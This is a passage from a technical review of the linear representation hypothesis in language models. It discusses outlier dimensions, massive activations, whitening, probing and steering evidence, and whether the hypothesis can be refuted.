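| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 15% |
| Word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% | 99% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 30% | 95% |

The low numbers in the last column show that the top coordinates are not constant. If they were, they would raise every cosine but leave the variation to the other coordinates. In these layers, one to three coordinates out of 768 largely determine which words count as similar. They respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, setting them to zero hardly changed the model's predictions, so the cosines mostly measured something that the model barely uses there.

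Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described the rarer effect in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They counted a value as massive if it exceeded 100 and was at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, a short text produced roughly 40,000 activation values at one layer, of which at most four were massive. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. The massive values appeared at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

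These four values hardly varied between texts. Setting them to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their usual averages had almost no effect. The model therefore depends on these values even though they contain almost no information about the text.

### Causes and extent in recent models

Researchers still disagree about what causes anisotropy in general. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) review explanations based on word frequency, the training objective and attention itself. They also propose that training preferentially strengthens the few directions along which activations already vary. In their experiments, such directions received more of the training signal than control directions did. They also cite evidence that some anisotropy is compatible with good performance, or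 even helps.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that one or two early layers create massive activations, usually through the MLP. These persist until a late layer cancels them by adding their negative. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers treat it the same way whatever text follows. More than 98% of tokens in the vocabulary produce massive activations when they come first.

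Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger to a single coordinate of the MLP's input in each of six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this coordinate was 8.8 for the first token of one random sequence, while the token's other coordinates were all below 2 in absolute value. Random inputs to the layer produced massive activations when their largest value was in this coordinate, but not when it was in either of two others. They also report that an approximation in the earlier explanation holds for only one of the six models.

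Some newer designs have eliminated massive activations but not outlier dimensions. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found both phenomena in Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS, which have modified attention layers, have no massive activations, but each still has coordinates that are persistently large for nearly all tokens. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) also reports strong anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B, whose embeddings are about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic of the six large models compared. Anisotropy also occurs outside transformers. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), the raw states of Mamba-130M, a state-space model, had an average cosine of 0.9999.

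Qiu and colleagues argue that outlier dimensions work through normalisation, the rescaling of activations to a standard length. The larger the outlier, the smaller the other coordinates become after rescaling. The model then multiplies the outlier by a very small learned weight, such as 0.006 when the average weight is about 1, so the outlier's main effect is to shrink the other coordinates.

It is less clear whether models need these outliers. Qiu and colleagues found that training failed when they capped activations at 100. But adding a gate that does the rescaling directly reduced the largest values from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss. Sun, Canziani and colleagues normalised each layer's output as well as its input, which reduced the largest values from 3,818 to 520 and also slightly improved predictions. Both groups also tried replacing normalisation with a function that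 treats each coordinate separately, which made Qiu and colleagues' model clearly worse but not the other group's. Either way, very large outliers seem to result from a common model design rather than from any property of language.

### Damage to the evidence for each sense

Evidence for the subspace sense often compares offsets, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man". A constant outlier does no harm here, because 100 − 100 = 0. An outlier that varies with the token does not cancel. Suppose the last coordinate is 120 at a full stop and 80 at any other token, and a careless dataset ends every French text, but no English one, with a full stop. Every offset then contains 40 in that coordinate. Even if the other 999 coordinates have nothing in common, two offsets have a cosine of about

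40² / (40² + 1,998) ≈ 0.44,

where 1,998 is the squared length that the ordinary coordinates contribute to each offset. This would look like strong evidence of a shared direction for French, although the direction stands for punctuation. Contrastive activation addition largely avoids the problem by recording both activations at an answer letter in the same position.

For the additive sense, outliers affect how many directions a set of activations seems to need. If the last coordinate is 100 or −100 at random, it accounts for 91% of the variance. A researcher who keeps enough principal components to explain 90% would keep just one, even though 999 other coordinates vary independently. The same coordinate would dominate the squared error that a sparse autoencoder is trained to reduce.

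A massive activation at a single token can have the same effect. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound on it. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation, and R the total squared length of all the others. If the activations are not centred, the strongest component accounts for at least

M / (M + R)

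of the total, because the first token's own direction already captures all of M. In LLaMA3 8B, the entropy of the components, which is low when a few of them dominate, normally drops to 0.02 in the middle layers. It stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 when the researchers removed the MLP output that creates the massive activation. So a low apparent dimension in middle layers can reflect one unusual token rather than a simple arrangement of concepts. Subtracting the average activation hardly helps, since one token in a thousand barely moves the average. Leaving out the affected tokens does.

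Linear probes are less vulnerable. A constant outlier just adds a constant to the probe's output, as the term b does. If large weights aren't penalized, a probe can also compensate for a coordinate's scale by changing the weight on that coordinate. This fits the finding in *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) that strongly anisotropic representations don't necessarily do worse on supervised tasks.

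With a penalty, by Emneby and colleagues' formula, a direction with variance σ² keeps a fraction σ²/(σ² + λ/n) of the weight it would otherwise have. With λ/n = 1, an outlier with a standard deviation of 100 keeps 99.99% of its weight, an ordinary coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 keeps 50%, and one with 0.1 keeps 1%. The probe therefore puts relatively more weight on the outlier whenever the outlier correlates with the label, even if only through punctuation. Emneby and colleagues found that penalised probes came closer to directions the model uses, but in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, large variance is a poor guide to whether the model uses a direction.

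For the intervention sense, outlier dimensions make a steering vector's strength hard to express. With the last coordinate fixed at 100, an activation in the example has a length of 105, but its ordinary coordinates have a length of only 32. A steering vector of length 10 in the ordinary coordinates is about a tenth of the full length and a third of the ordinary length. The second ratio is more informative because normalisation shrinks the vector and the ordinary coordinates by the same factor. "Ten percent of the activation's length" can therefore mean a mild intervention in one model and a strong one in another. At a token with a massive activation of 2,600, the vector of length 10 turns the activation by only about 0.2 degrees.

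Yao and colleagues point out that steering methods also differ in how they scale their vectors. Contrastive activation addition gives vectors the same length across behaviours but not across layers, where activations grow longer with depth. Another method leaves vector lengths unchanged. The same coefficient can therefore produce different steering strengths in different studies.

An outlier in the steering vector also weakens every feature in the ordinary coordinates, including those unrelated to French. In the full-stop example, the difference of means has 40 in its last coordinate. Adding it to an activation raises that coordinate from 80 to 120, and normalisation then shrinks the activation's original values in the ordinary coordinates by 31%.

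### Corrections and their side effects

The simplest remedy is to report the average cosine of random pairs as a baseline. Ethayarajh subtracts this baseline from the measured cosine, but the difference can be misleadingly small. Suppose the ordinary coordinates of two related words have a cosine of 0.5. Including the constant outlier of 100 raises the cosine to 0.955. Subtracting the baseline of 0.909 then leaves 0.045, less than a tenth of the original 0.5.

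Centring subtracts the average activation, which removes a constant outlier, but the result depends on which texts are averaged. If a dataset consists of joyful and sad texts, the two group averages always point in exactly opposite directions after centring, because the overall average lies on the line between them. Their cosine of −1 comes from the subtraction and is not evidence that the model treats joy and sadness as opposites.

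Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so it works on outliers that vary. Timkey and van Schijndel tested both methods by comparing cosines with human ratings of how similar words are. Standardising improved agreement in all but the early layers of BERT. Centring helped in most cases but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers vary a great deal. After standardising, late layers matched human ratings about as well as middle ones, which undermined earlier claims that models represent word meaning less well in their late layers. But standardising magnifies coordinates that hardly vary and may contain mostly noise. It also works on one coordinate at a time, so it can miss a dominant direction spread over many coordinates.

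Whitening deals with such directions too. As *Compression Hacking* (2025) describes it, whitening centres the activations and transforms them so that their covariance matrix becomes the identity:

z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ),

where μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix. Every direction then has a variance of 1, and different coordinates are uncorrelated. But this magnifies faint directions even more thoroughly, and it forces the data into a regular shape that a researcher could mistake for a discovery.

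All these methods change only the measurements. Deleting outliers from the running model can make its predictions worse. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in the last layer of each of eight models. In Pythia-12B, setting 36 of its 5,120 coordinates to zero reduced next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. Removing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points in any model. When the researchers kept only the 36 outliers, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, most often "the". In most of the models, the outliers seem to push predictions toward common words, and the other coordinates counteract this when a rarer word fits better. Two models, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, lost almost no accuracy without their outliers, so a coordinate's size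 alone doesn't show whether it matters.

### The same geometry for random concepts

Park and colleagues reported right angles between concepts at the output layer, and whitening is central to a dispute about this result. Their causal inner product amounts to measuring angles after whitening the unembedding vectors. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran Park and colleagues' code on concepts that should not have this structure.

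One test used invented categories of about 100 unrelated words each. One category included "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", and another included "sandwich", "plank" and "rainbow". These categories produced the same near-right angles as animals and mammals. Their vectors also formed the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions), like those for real categories. Both patterns also appeared when the researchers replaced the unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

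A small example shows why. If a vocabulary has no more tokens than the space has dimensions, and their vectors are linearly independent, a whitening transformation can make all the vectors orthogonal (leaving aside a small correction for centring). Let a, b and c be three such vectors of length 1, and put their tokens in an arbitrary category. The vector a + b + c has an inner product of 1 with each member and 0 with every other token, just as Park and colleagues' theory requires of a category vector. The step from a to b is at right angles to it, because

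(b − a)·(a + b + c) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The same calculation works for any grouping, however meaningless.

Real vocabularies are larger than d, so whitening can't make every pair exactly orthogonal. But the cosine between two random vectors is typically only about 1/√d, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues conclude that right angles are informative only if the cosines are clearly smaller than this. The simplices are no more surprising, because three random points almost always form a triangle, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a handful of random points almost always form the corresponding higher-dimensional shape.

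Another of their tests is less convincing. They found that words for joy lay close to zero along the direction for sadness, and argued that the values should be negative because the two emotions are opposites. But Park and colleagues' theory predicts zero for any word outside a category.

A reader commenting on the post also questions the original plot, which showed mammal words on the positive side of both the animal and the mammal directions. Those same words had helped to determine both directions, so they would have ended up there anyway. The same objection applies to the plot for invented categories.

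Given this criticism, right angles and simplices aren't evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy of concepts. The criticism doesn't affect Park and colleagues' test on held-out words from real categories. An invented category should fail that test, because knowing that it contains "toaster" and "penguin" gives no way to predict that it also contains "cactus". The alignment of word pairs with their concept's direction also doesn't depend on right angles between concepts.

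This affects part of the steering result. The male⇒female vector could not favour "queen" over "king" unless the word pairs shared a direction. But its lack of effect on capitalisation is weak evidence that training taught the model to keep sex and capitalisation separate, because two arbitrary directions would probably also be nearly orthogonal after whitening. The near-orthogonality is still useful for steering the model.

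## Which sense the published findings test

Park and colleagues tested three of the four senses on the same concepts, but most well-known studies test only one or two, often at a different layer and with a looser definition of the feature. Later papers tend to cite them all as evidence for a single hypothesis.

### Five well-known findings

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models tens of thousands of names, such as "Fenway Park" and "Cleopatra", and trained linear probes to predict where each place is or when each person died. For places around the world, the linear probe for the largest model explained 91% of the variation in coordinates on held-out names, and a nonlinear probe explained 93%. For places in New York City, the linear probe explained only 36%. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that space and time are represented linearly, "or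 at the very least are linearly decodable".

Gurnee and Tegmark also raised a serious objection to their own result. The model might store only which country a place is in, and the probe could then add up these country features, weighted by each country's latitude. The map would then come from the probe's training labels. To check, they left whole countries out of the probe's training. The error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features of its own, but *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they "demonstrated" it. Modell has since found that many of the linearly readable functions of location in Llama-2-7B can be rotated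 so that each picks out one U.S. state. The rotation favours such patterns, so this doesn't settle whether the model stores states or coordinates.

For sentiment, the evidence includes interventions. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to find a direction from negative to positive sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia models. In GPT-2's first layer, the five directions had pairwise cosines between 0.73 and 0.99, and the researchers interpreted them as noisy versions of a single direction. But in Pythia-1.4B, swapping the component along the direction found by distributed alignment search reversed the model's sentiment classification on 53.5% of real film reviews, compared with 17.4% for the difference-of-means direction. Distributed alignment search has an advantage on this test because it trains on such swaps.

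The work on truth comes closer to testing several senses. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and compared the directions that separate true from false statements on different topics. This comparison partly tests the subspace sense, and the results were mixed. In LLaMA-2-13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, while in the 70B model they shared a direction.

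They also added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements. A score of 1 means the model then labels these statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13B model, a difference-of-means probe computed from statements about cities scored 0.77, and an ordinary linear probe trained on the same statements scored 0.13, although the two probes classified statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

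Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, defined linear representation as decodability. They prompted three models to write statements as 552 U.S. lawmakers, then used the output of single attention heads to predict each lawmaker's position on a liberal–conservative scale that political scientists compute from votes. The best head in Llama-2-7b-chat reached a rank correlation of 0.854 on held-out lawmakers, compared with about 0.15 for shuffled scores.

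Much of this could come from party membership. If two parties of equal size don't overlap on the scale, a probe that separates them perfectly but orders the members of each party at random has a rank correlation of 0.75. So the probe seems to pick up some differences within the parties, but fewer than one might infer from 0.854 alone. The same probes ranked news outlets by their political slant, with a correlation of 0.798 for Llama, which is some evidence that they track a broader concept than party membership. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn more generally, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, that studying political opinions along a single axis can confuse different concepts.

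Adding the probe vectors at 64 or more heads made the models' essays more liberal or more conservative. On some issues, such as gun control, the liberal essays were also much longer.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They found the Golden Gate Bridge feature this way, and nobody had defined it in advance. According to Anthropic, the feature responds to mentions of the bridge in many languages. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name fits only the strongest activations, and that when the feature is active, the input usually has nothing to do with the bridge.

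When Anthropic turned the feature up, Claude's answers began to focus on the bridge. This supports only the weaker version of the intervention sense. If a question is about something else and the answer turns to the bridge, the intervention has also affected other concepts.

### The findings side by side

The table compares these five findings with five others. Two of the others are Park and colleagues' word pairs and the circles found by Engels and colleagues. The other three, from 2025 and 2026, are Modell's release years, McCoy and colleagues' pairs of words and roles, and the character counts of Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues.

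| Finding | Model and layer | Feature definition | Measurement | Senses tested | Senses untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space and time | Llama-2, 7B to 70B; accuracy levels off halfway | Coordinates of places; dates of people, works and headlines | Variation explained on held-out names | Decodability | Subspace, additive, intervention |
| Sentiment | GPT-2 small, Pythia; best near the middle | Positive or negative words and film reviews | Word classification, swaps, added vectors | Decodability, intervention | Subspace, additive |
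| Truth | LLaMA-2, 7B to 70B; layer 15 in the 13B model | Truth of short factual statements | Accuracy on other topics, added vectors | Decodability, intervention, partly subspace | Additive |
| Political perspective | Three 7B models; mostly layers 10 to 20 | Lawmakers' voting scores | Rank correlation, added probe vectors | Decodability, intervention | Subspace, additive |
| Golden Gate Bridge | Claude 3 Sonnet; a middle layer | None in advance | Inputs that activate it, effect of turning it up | Intervention, partly decodability | Subspace, additive (assumed) |
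| Word pairs | LLaMA-2-7B; last layer | 27 sets of word pairs | Left-out offsets, inner products, changes in log-odds | Subspace, decodability, intervention | Additive |
| Days and months | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B; mainly early layers | Day or month in the prompt | Swapped positions on a circle | Subspace (a plane), intervention by swapping | Additive |
| Characters in a line | Claude 3.5 Haiku; early layers | Number of characters so far | Variation explained, swaps in six dimensions | Decodability, subspace, intervention by swapping | Additive |
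| Release years | Llama-2-7B; steering works best at layers 8 and 14 | Year of a song, film or book | Variation explained for functions of the year, added vectors | Decodability, intervention | Subspace, additive (assumed) |
| Words in roles | GPT-OSS; every layer | Words and roles in templates | Edits of single word–role pairs | Additive (one vector per pair), intervention | Decodability |

The entries for intervention somewhat overstate the evidence. Park and colleagues checked that steering for one concept left other named concepts unchanged, but most of the other experiments mainly measured the effect on the target concept.

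### How papers use the hypothesis

In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues sort 67 papers into eight groups by how the papers use the hypothesis. Some papers appear in more than one group.

| Use of the hypothesis | Papers |
|---|---|
| Theory that supports it | 4 |
| Examples that support it | 11 |
| Counterexamples | 6 |
| Analysis of when it holds | 1 |
| Statistical tests | 2 |
| Discussion of its limits | 7 |
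| Assumption in a theory | 5 |
| Assumption to justify a method | 38 |

More than half of the surveyed papers assume the hypothesis to justify a tool such as a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder or a steering vector. The exact share means little, because the survey covers only some of the papers that discuss the hypothesis by name.

If the hypothesis is false for some model and feature, theorems that assume it don't apply there. The results of a steering experiment remain true of the model tested, but the researchers no longer have that reason to expect a linear method to be the right one, and a nonlinear method might have done better. White and colleagues (2021), for example, recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately with a nonlinear probe than with comparable linear ones.

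*Scaling Monosemanticity* both assumes the hypothesis and supports it. This is reasonable as long as it assumes one sense and supports another. Training a sparse autoencoder assumes the additive sense, and steering the model by turning up a feature tests the intervention sense. Citing the steering result as evidence for the additive sense would be circular.

### Last-layer theory and middle-layer evidence

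Park and colleagues' theorems apply only to the last layer, as does the argument of Jiang and colleagues (2024) that the softmax formula and the training loss promote linear structure. Yet probes and steering usually work best in middle layers. Lee and colleagues give the examples of sentiment, political perspective, and six traits studied by Agarwal and colleagues (2025), including refusal and sycophancy, for which layer 15 of 28 worked best. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) is one exception. Its most accurate political probe for LLaMA-3.1-8B was at layer 30 of 32, even though it describes its findings as in line with those of Kim and colleagues.

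However, reading and steering follow different patterns across layers. Probes for space and time improve through the first half of the network and then level off, while steering gets worse in late layers. Modell measured both for release years in Llama-2-7B. Functions of the year remained readable in late layers, but adding vectors had no effect from layer 20 of 32 onwards.

One likely reason is that Modell added the vectors at the last token of the title, while the model gives the year at a later token. Attention layers must carry the information to that later token, and they may have finished by layer 20. Steering the title token after that would fail if later layers no longer use the year at that position, even if it is still linearly represented there. This can't explain why Kim and colleagues also found almost no effect in late layers, since they steered at every new token. In their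 case, too few layers may have remained to turn a political slant into different words.

Researchers have also proposed more general explanations. Tigges and colleagues speculate that models form abstract concepts in their middle layers. Skean and colleagues (2025) use information theory, geometry and stability to explain why middle layers often provide better representations than the last one. But Lee and colleagues consider it an open problem why middle-layer representations are more often *linear*.

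Part of the mismatch comes from comparing different features. Park and colleagues' concepts are properties of the next word, and steering for them works well at the last layer. Most probes read properties of the text so far, which matter at the last layer only if they affect the next word. The theorems therefore neither contradict nor explain the middle-layer results.

Lee and colleagues add that the nonlinear representations in their survey, including the helix for numbers, were most often in the last layer. That classification is doubtful because the helix for a sum forms in GPT-J's middle layers, and the circles for days and months aren't in the last layer either.

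### Inferences that go too far

Researchers often conclude from a successful probe that the model stores the concept as a direction. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites probing research as evidence that ideological dimensions are "internally represented geometric structures", although accurate predictions show only that these dimensions can be decoded. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) takes the "truth direction" to be the vector perpendicular to the plane that separates true from false statements. Marks and Tegmark had already pointed out that this vector can differ from the truth direction when the truth direction isn't perpendicular to another feature's direction.

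Successful steering can likewise lead researchers to conclude that the model itself uses the direction. Modell writes that the curve for release years "is used by the model", because adding vectors along it changed the years the model gave. The method estimates how much each year contributes to the activation, but the experiment added 100 times that amount. How later layers respond to such a large change is weak evidence about what they do with the usual amount.

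Marks and Tegmark give another reason for caution. They used text unrelated to truth to compute a direction that separates likely final words from unlikely ones. This direction classified true and false statements poorly overall, but steering LLaMA-2-13B by adding it scored 0.70, close to the 0.77 for the direction computed from statements about cities. Likelihood may explain this, because among the statements they used for steering, the true ones were usually also the likely ones.

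A third mistake is to extend a last-layer theorem to a middle layer. Lee and colleagues warn against this, but an appendix to their survey argues that the subspace, decodability and intervention senses can be unified at any layer. Part of the argument is that if h·v measures a feature, adding αv to the activation changes the measurement linearly:

(h + αv)·v = h·v + α‖v‖².

This is true of any vector v, even a random one. It shows that adding v changes the probe's output, whereas Park and colleagues' theorem is about the probabilities the model assigns to words.

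A single feature is also weak evidence that models represent features linearly in general, particularly since researchers tend to choose features that are easy to label. Tigges and colleagues present the sentiment direction as "further evidence for the linear representation hypothesis", which they describe as a general tendency of models. Results for one concept may not even apply to another with the same name. Lee and colleagues point out that "gender" in Park and colleagues' work is the step from "king" to "queen", while in *Scaling Monosemanticity* it is bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question".

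### The least tested sense

The additive sense has had the least direct testing. Sparse autoencoders and Modell's method both assume it. The only direct test that Lee and colleagues describe is by Guo and colleagues (2025), who studied attributes such as gender, age and occupation. They found that embeddings combine these attributes more additively than expected if the attributes were randomly reassigned. This is a weak test, because embeddings can be far from additive and still exceed that baseline.

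A stricter test would use four texts: one with neither of two features, one with each feature alone, and one with both. If the activation is a weighted sum and nothing else differs, then

h(both) − h(first only) − h(second only) + h(neither) = 0.

On the original graph paper, "reine" − "roi" − "queen" + "king" is (4, 3) − (4, 1) − (1, 3) + (1, 1) = (0, 0). In a real model, the length of the remainder relative to the effect of each feature alone would measure how far the features' effects are from adding.

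Zhang and McCoy (2026) come close to such a test. In three language models, adding one vector for each word in its role left 26% to 36% of the variance unexplained. That is a substantial departure from addition, unless training missed the best fit. McCoy and colleagues' results favour addition more, since their formula could often predict the vectors of word–role pairs that they had withheld. *The Shape of Beliefs* found that the shifts for a distribution's mean and spread don't combine by addition. All three studies used simple inputs with few varying parts, so it is unknown how well addition holds in ordinary text, where many more features are present at once.

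## Can the hypothesis be refuted?

Zhang and McCoy could not account for 26% to 36% of the variance, which refutes the claim that activations in those models are exactly sums of one vector per word and role. The activations could still be roughly such sums, or some other list of features could fit them better. Whether a result counts against the hypothesis depends on how much the hypothesis claims and on what its defenders may change afterwards.

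### All features or some features

In 2024, Lewis Smith distinguished two forms of the hypothesis, and Lee and colleagues adopt this distinction in their survey. The strong form is that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak form is that some of them are.

A single counterexample, such as the circle for the days of the week, refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, which says that every feature has one direction. A weaker form, that nearly all features are linear, is compatible with a few counterexamples but not many. For example, if at least 95% of the features on an agreed list were linear, a random sample of 100 would contain 15 or more nonlinear ones less than once in a thousand draws. But there is no agreed list. Researchers choose features that are easy to label, so the share of linear features in published work is a poor estimate of the share in a network.

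The weak form, by contrast, is hard to refute, because someone would have to show that no network represents any feature linearly. One good example makes it true, and Park and colleagues' word pairs supply about 26. Lee and colleagues therefore call it the hardest form to handle, and object that a few examples don't make it true in general. Read literally, it doesn't have to hold in general, but then it is of little use. Someone who wants to train a linear probe for deception in a new model needs to know whether that model represents deception linearly, and word pairs like king and queen don't show this. Lee and colleagues also point out that the models keep changing, whereas physicists can keep gathering evidence about the same universe.

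### Ways to explain away a counterexample

A defender of the weak form can answer any counterexample with what Lee and colleagues paraphrase as "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" They could say this about the vector that steers for four tasks in Hewitt's experiments, because the model may never produce it. The reply is reasonable if someone has said beforehand what counts as a feature and how to check, but it is circular if a feature is defined as whatever has a direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This comes close to the circular definition, because a neuron has a fixed output vector, and a property that networks always store in some other way might never qualify.

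Researchers can also defend the hypothesis by redefining the feature. In Othello-GPT, linear probes failed for black and white discs but succeeded for "mine" and "yours". This redefinition was justified because it led to a further prediction, that adding the probe's vectors would change which moves the network chose, and the prediction came true. Without such a test, redefinition could protect the hypothesis from any failed probe, because we could pick any vector w, define the feature as w·h, where h is the activation vector, and find that it is perfectly linear.

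For the additive sense, the easiest way out is to count a product, such as "both at once", as a new feature. With n features that are on or off, there are 2ⁿ combinations. A constant plus one vector for every possible group of features also has 2ⁿ terms, so it fits any activations whatsoever. Allowing vectors only for single features and pairs restores some content. With three features, this gives seven terms for eight combinations, so the activation with all three on must equal

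h(1,1,0) + h(1,0,1) + h(0,1,1) − h(1,0,0) − h(0,1,0) − h(0,0,1) + h(0,0,0).

Another option is to allow more dimensions. The average activations for the seven days of the week always fit in six dimensions once we subtract their overall mean, so a claim that they lie in a six-dimensional linear subspace can't fail. After Engels and colleagues reported circular features, Olah revised Anthropic's definition to admit features with several dimensions. The 2022 paper had already promised an appendix on such features, though it never appeared, so the revision wasn't purely an afterthought. The revised definition still rules out representations in which two values of a concept differ only in the length of their vectors.

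Finally, one can test a different layer. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line along a strongly curved path in early layers, while in later layers a flat boundary separates the words that fit on the line from those that don't. A failure in one layer is therefore not evidence against a claim about another. But testing many layers makes a false positive more likely. If a useless probe had a 5% chance of passing a test at each of 32 layers, and the layers were independent, it would pass in at least one layer 81% of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

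### Stating the claim before the test

Lee and colleagues propose to block these moves by making every choice part of the claim: the model, the location in it, the feature y, the distribution D of test inputs, a loss ℓ and a tolerance ε. They then distinguish two claims.

- Formation: the feature is linearly represented if there are a matrix W and a vector b for which the average of ℓ(Wh(x) + b, y(x)), over texts x from D, is at most ε.
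- Use: given such a representation, the model uses it if a specified intervention on h changes the output in the way that changing the feature should.

The feature's value can be a class, a number or another activation, as in the affine maps for relations. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its average is the error rate.

By this standard, with ε = 0.05, the claim that Othello-GPT linearly represents squares as black, white or empty fails even at the best layer, while the claim about "mine", "yours" and empty passes there. The second result doesn't change the first, because they are now different claims. Linear probes could read the board from the one-layer Othello network, but the network didn't use it, which shows why the claim that a representation forms should be separate from the claim that the network uses it.

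The definition still needs repair because it allows W to be zero, in which case the probe ignores the activation. Over a whole game, about half of all Othello squares are empty, so with ε = 0.6 a probe that always answers "empty" would pass, and every network would count as linearly representing the board. The tolerance ε should therefore be lower than the error of the best constant guess and, if the claim is about learning, lower than the error of a probe on an untrained network. The test distribution D matters just as much. If D consists only of 1,000 recorded statements and the activations have 4,096 dimensions, then by Cover's theorem a linear probe can usually fit any true-or-false labels without error.

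Lee and colleagues' definition doesn't unify all the ways researchers have studied the hypothesis, although they say it does. Its formation part is the decodability sense. The earlier example (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂) satisfies the definition for both of its features, although they don't add and the first has no constant offset, so the definition can't test the additive or subspace sense. The part about use doesn't require the intervention to be linear.

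The greater drawback is that a result for one feature at layer 15 of Llama-2-7B can't be extended to layer 16, another feature or Llama 3. Lee and colleagues accept this and leave open why some combinations of feature, layer and model are linear and others are not. One early suggestion is that networks tend to use representations from which they can retrieve information with little computation, but this remains largely speculative.

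A general claim can still be refutable if it specifies in advance which combinations should be linear. Merullo and colleagues, for example, found that relations had good linear maps on average when their subjects and objects appeared together often enough in the training data. Someone could count the co-occurrences for a new set of relations, predict which ones will have good maps, and test the prediction. The threshold differs between models, so the rule would have to predict the threshold too.

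### Statistical tests

Two groups have tested linear structure with formal statistics. Each started from a null hypothesis, which is the assumption that a test is designed to reject.

In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding concept vectors gives the embedding of a combination of concepts. For sentences, they used 2,458 requests such as "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?", labelled with concepts such as location, theatre name and genre. The requests contained 90 combinations of 47 concepts. They averaged the embeddings for each combination, left one combination out, and fitted one vector per concept to the remaining averages. They then added the vectors for the concepts in the missing combination and compared the sum with that combination's actual average.

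Their null hypothesis was that concepts and embeddings are unrelated. To simulate this, they shuffled which concepts were paired with which embeddings 100 times. The last two columns show how often the actual embedding was among the five closest to the prediction.

| Model | Cosine, real | Cosine, shuffled | Among closest five, real | Among closest five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
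| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

The shuffled baseline is valuable because high cosines can be meaningless. In an untrained BERT model, the cosine was 0.9884 for the real pairs and 0.9882 for the shuffled ones.

Beating the baseline is weak evidence for addition, though. Suppose a one-dimensional embedding is 0 when two features are both off, 1 when only one is on, and 3 when both are on. The second feature adds 1 when the first is off and 2 when it is on. If the four combinations are equally common, the best additive fit still explains 95% of the variance. With enough data, this would easily reject the null hypothesis, even though addition fails badly. In the real results, over 40% of the predictions also missed the closest five. Guo and colleagues note that such failures could come from nonlinearity or from concepts missing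 from their list, so a defender of the hypothesis can still add more features.

The other test concerns decodability in image networks. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) first proved when linear decoding should work. They assume that each image comes from a point on a sphere, that the points for each class cluster around a class vector in a bell-shaped pattern (a von Mises–Fisher distribution), and that different points always produce different images. If the classes are numerous and varied enough, a network that minimises the cross-entropy loss perfectly will represent each image as a linear transformation of its original point. In simulations with 100 classes, a linear map recovered 99.8% of the variance in the original points when they had 5 dimensions, but only 82.1% when they had 20.

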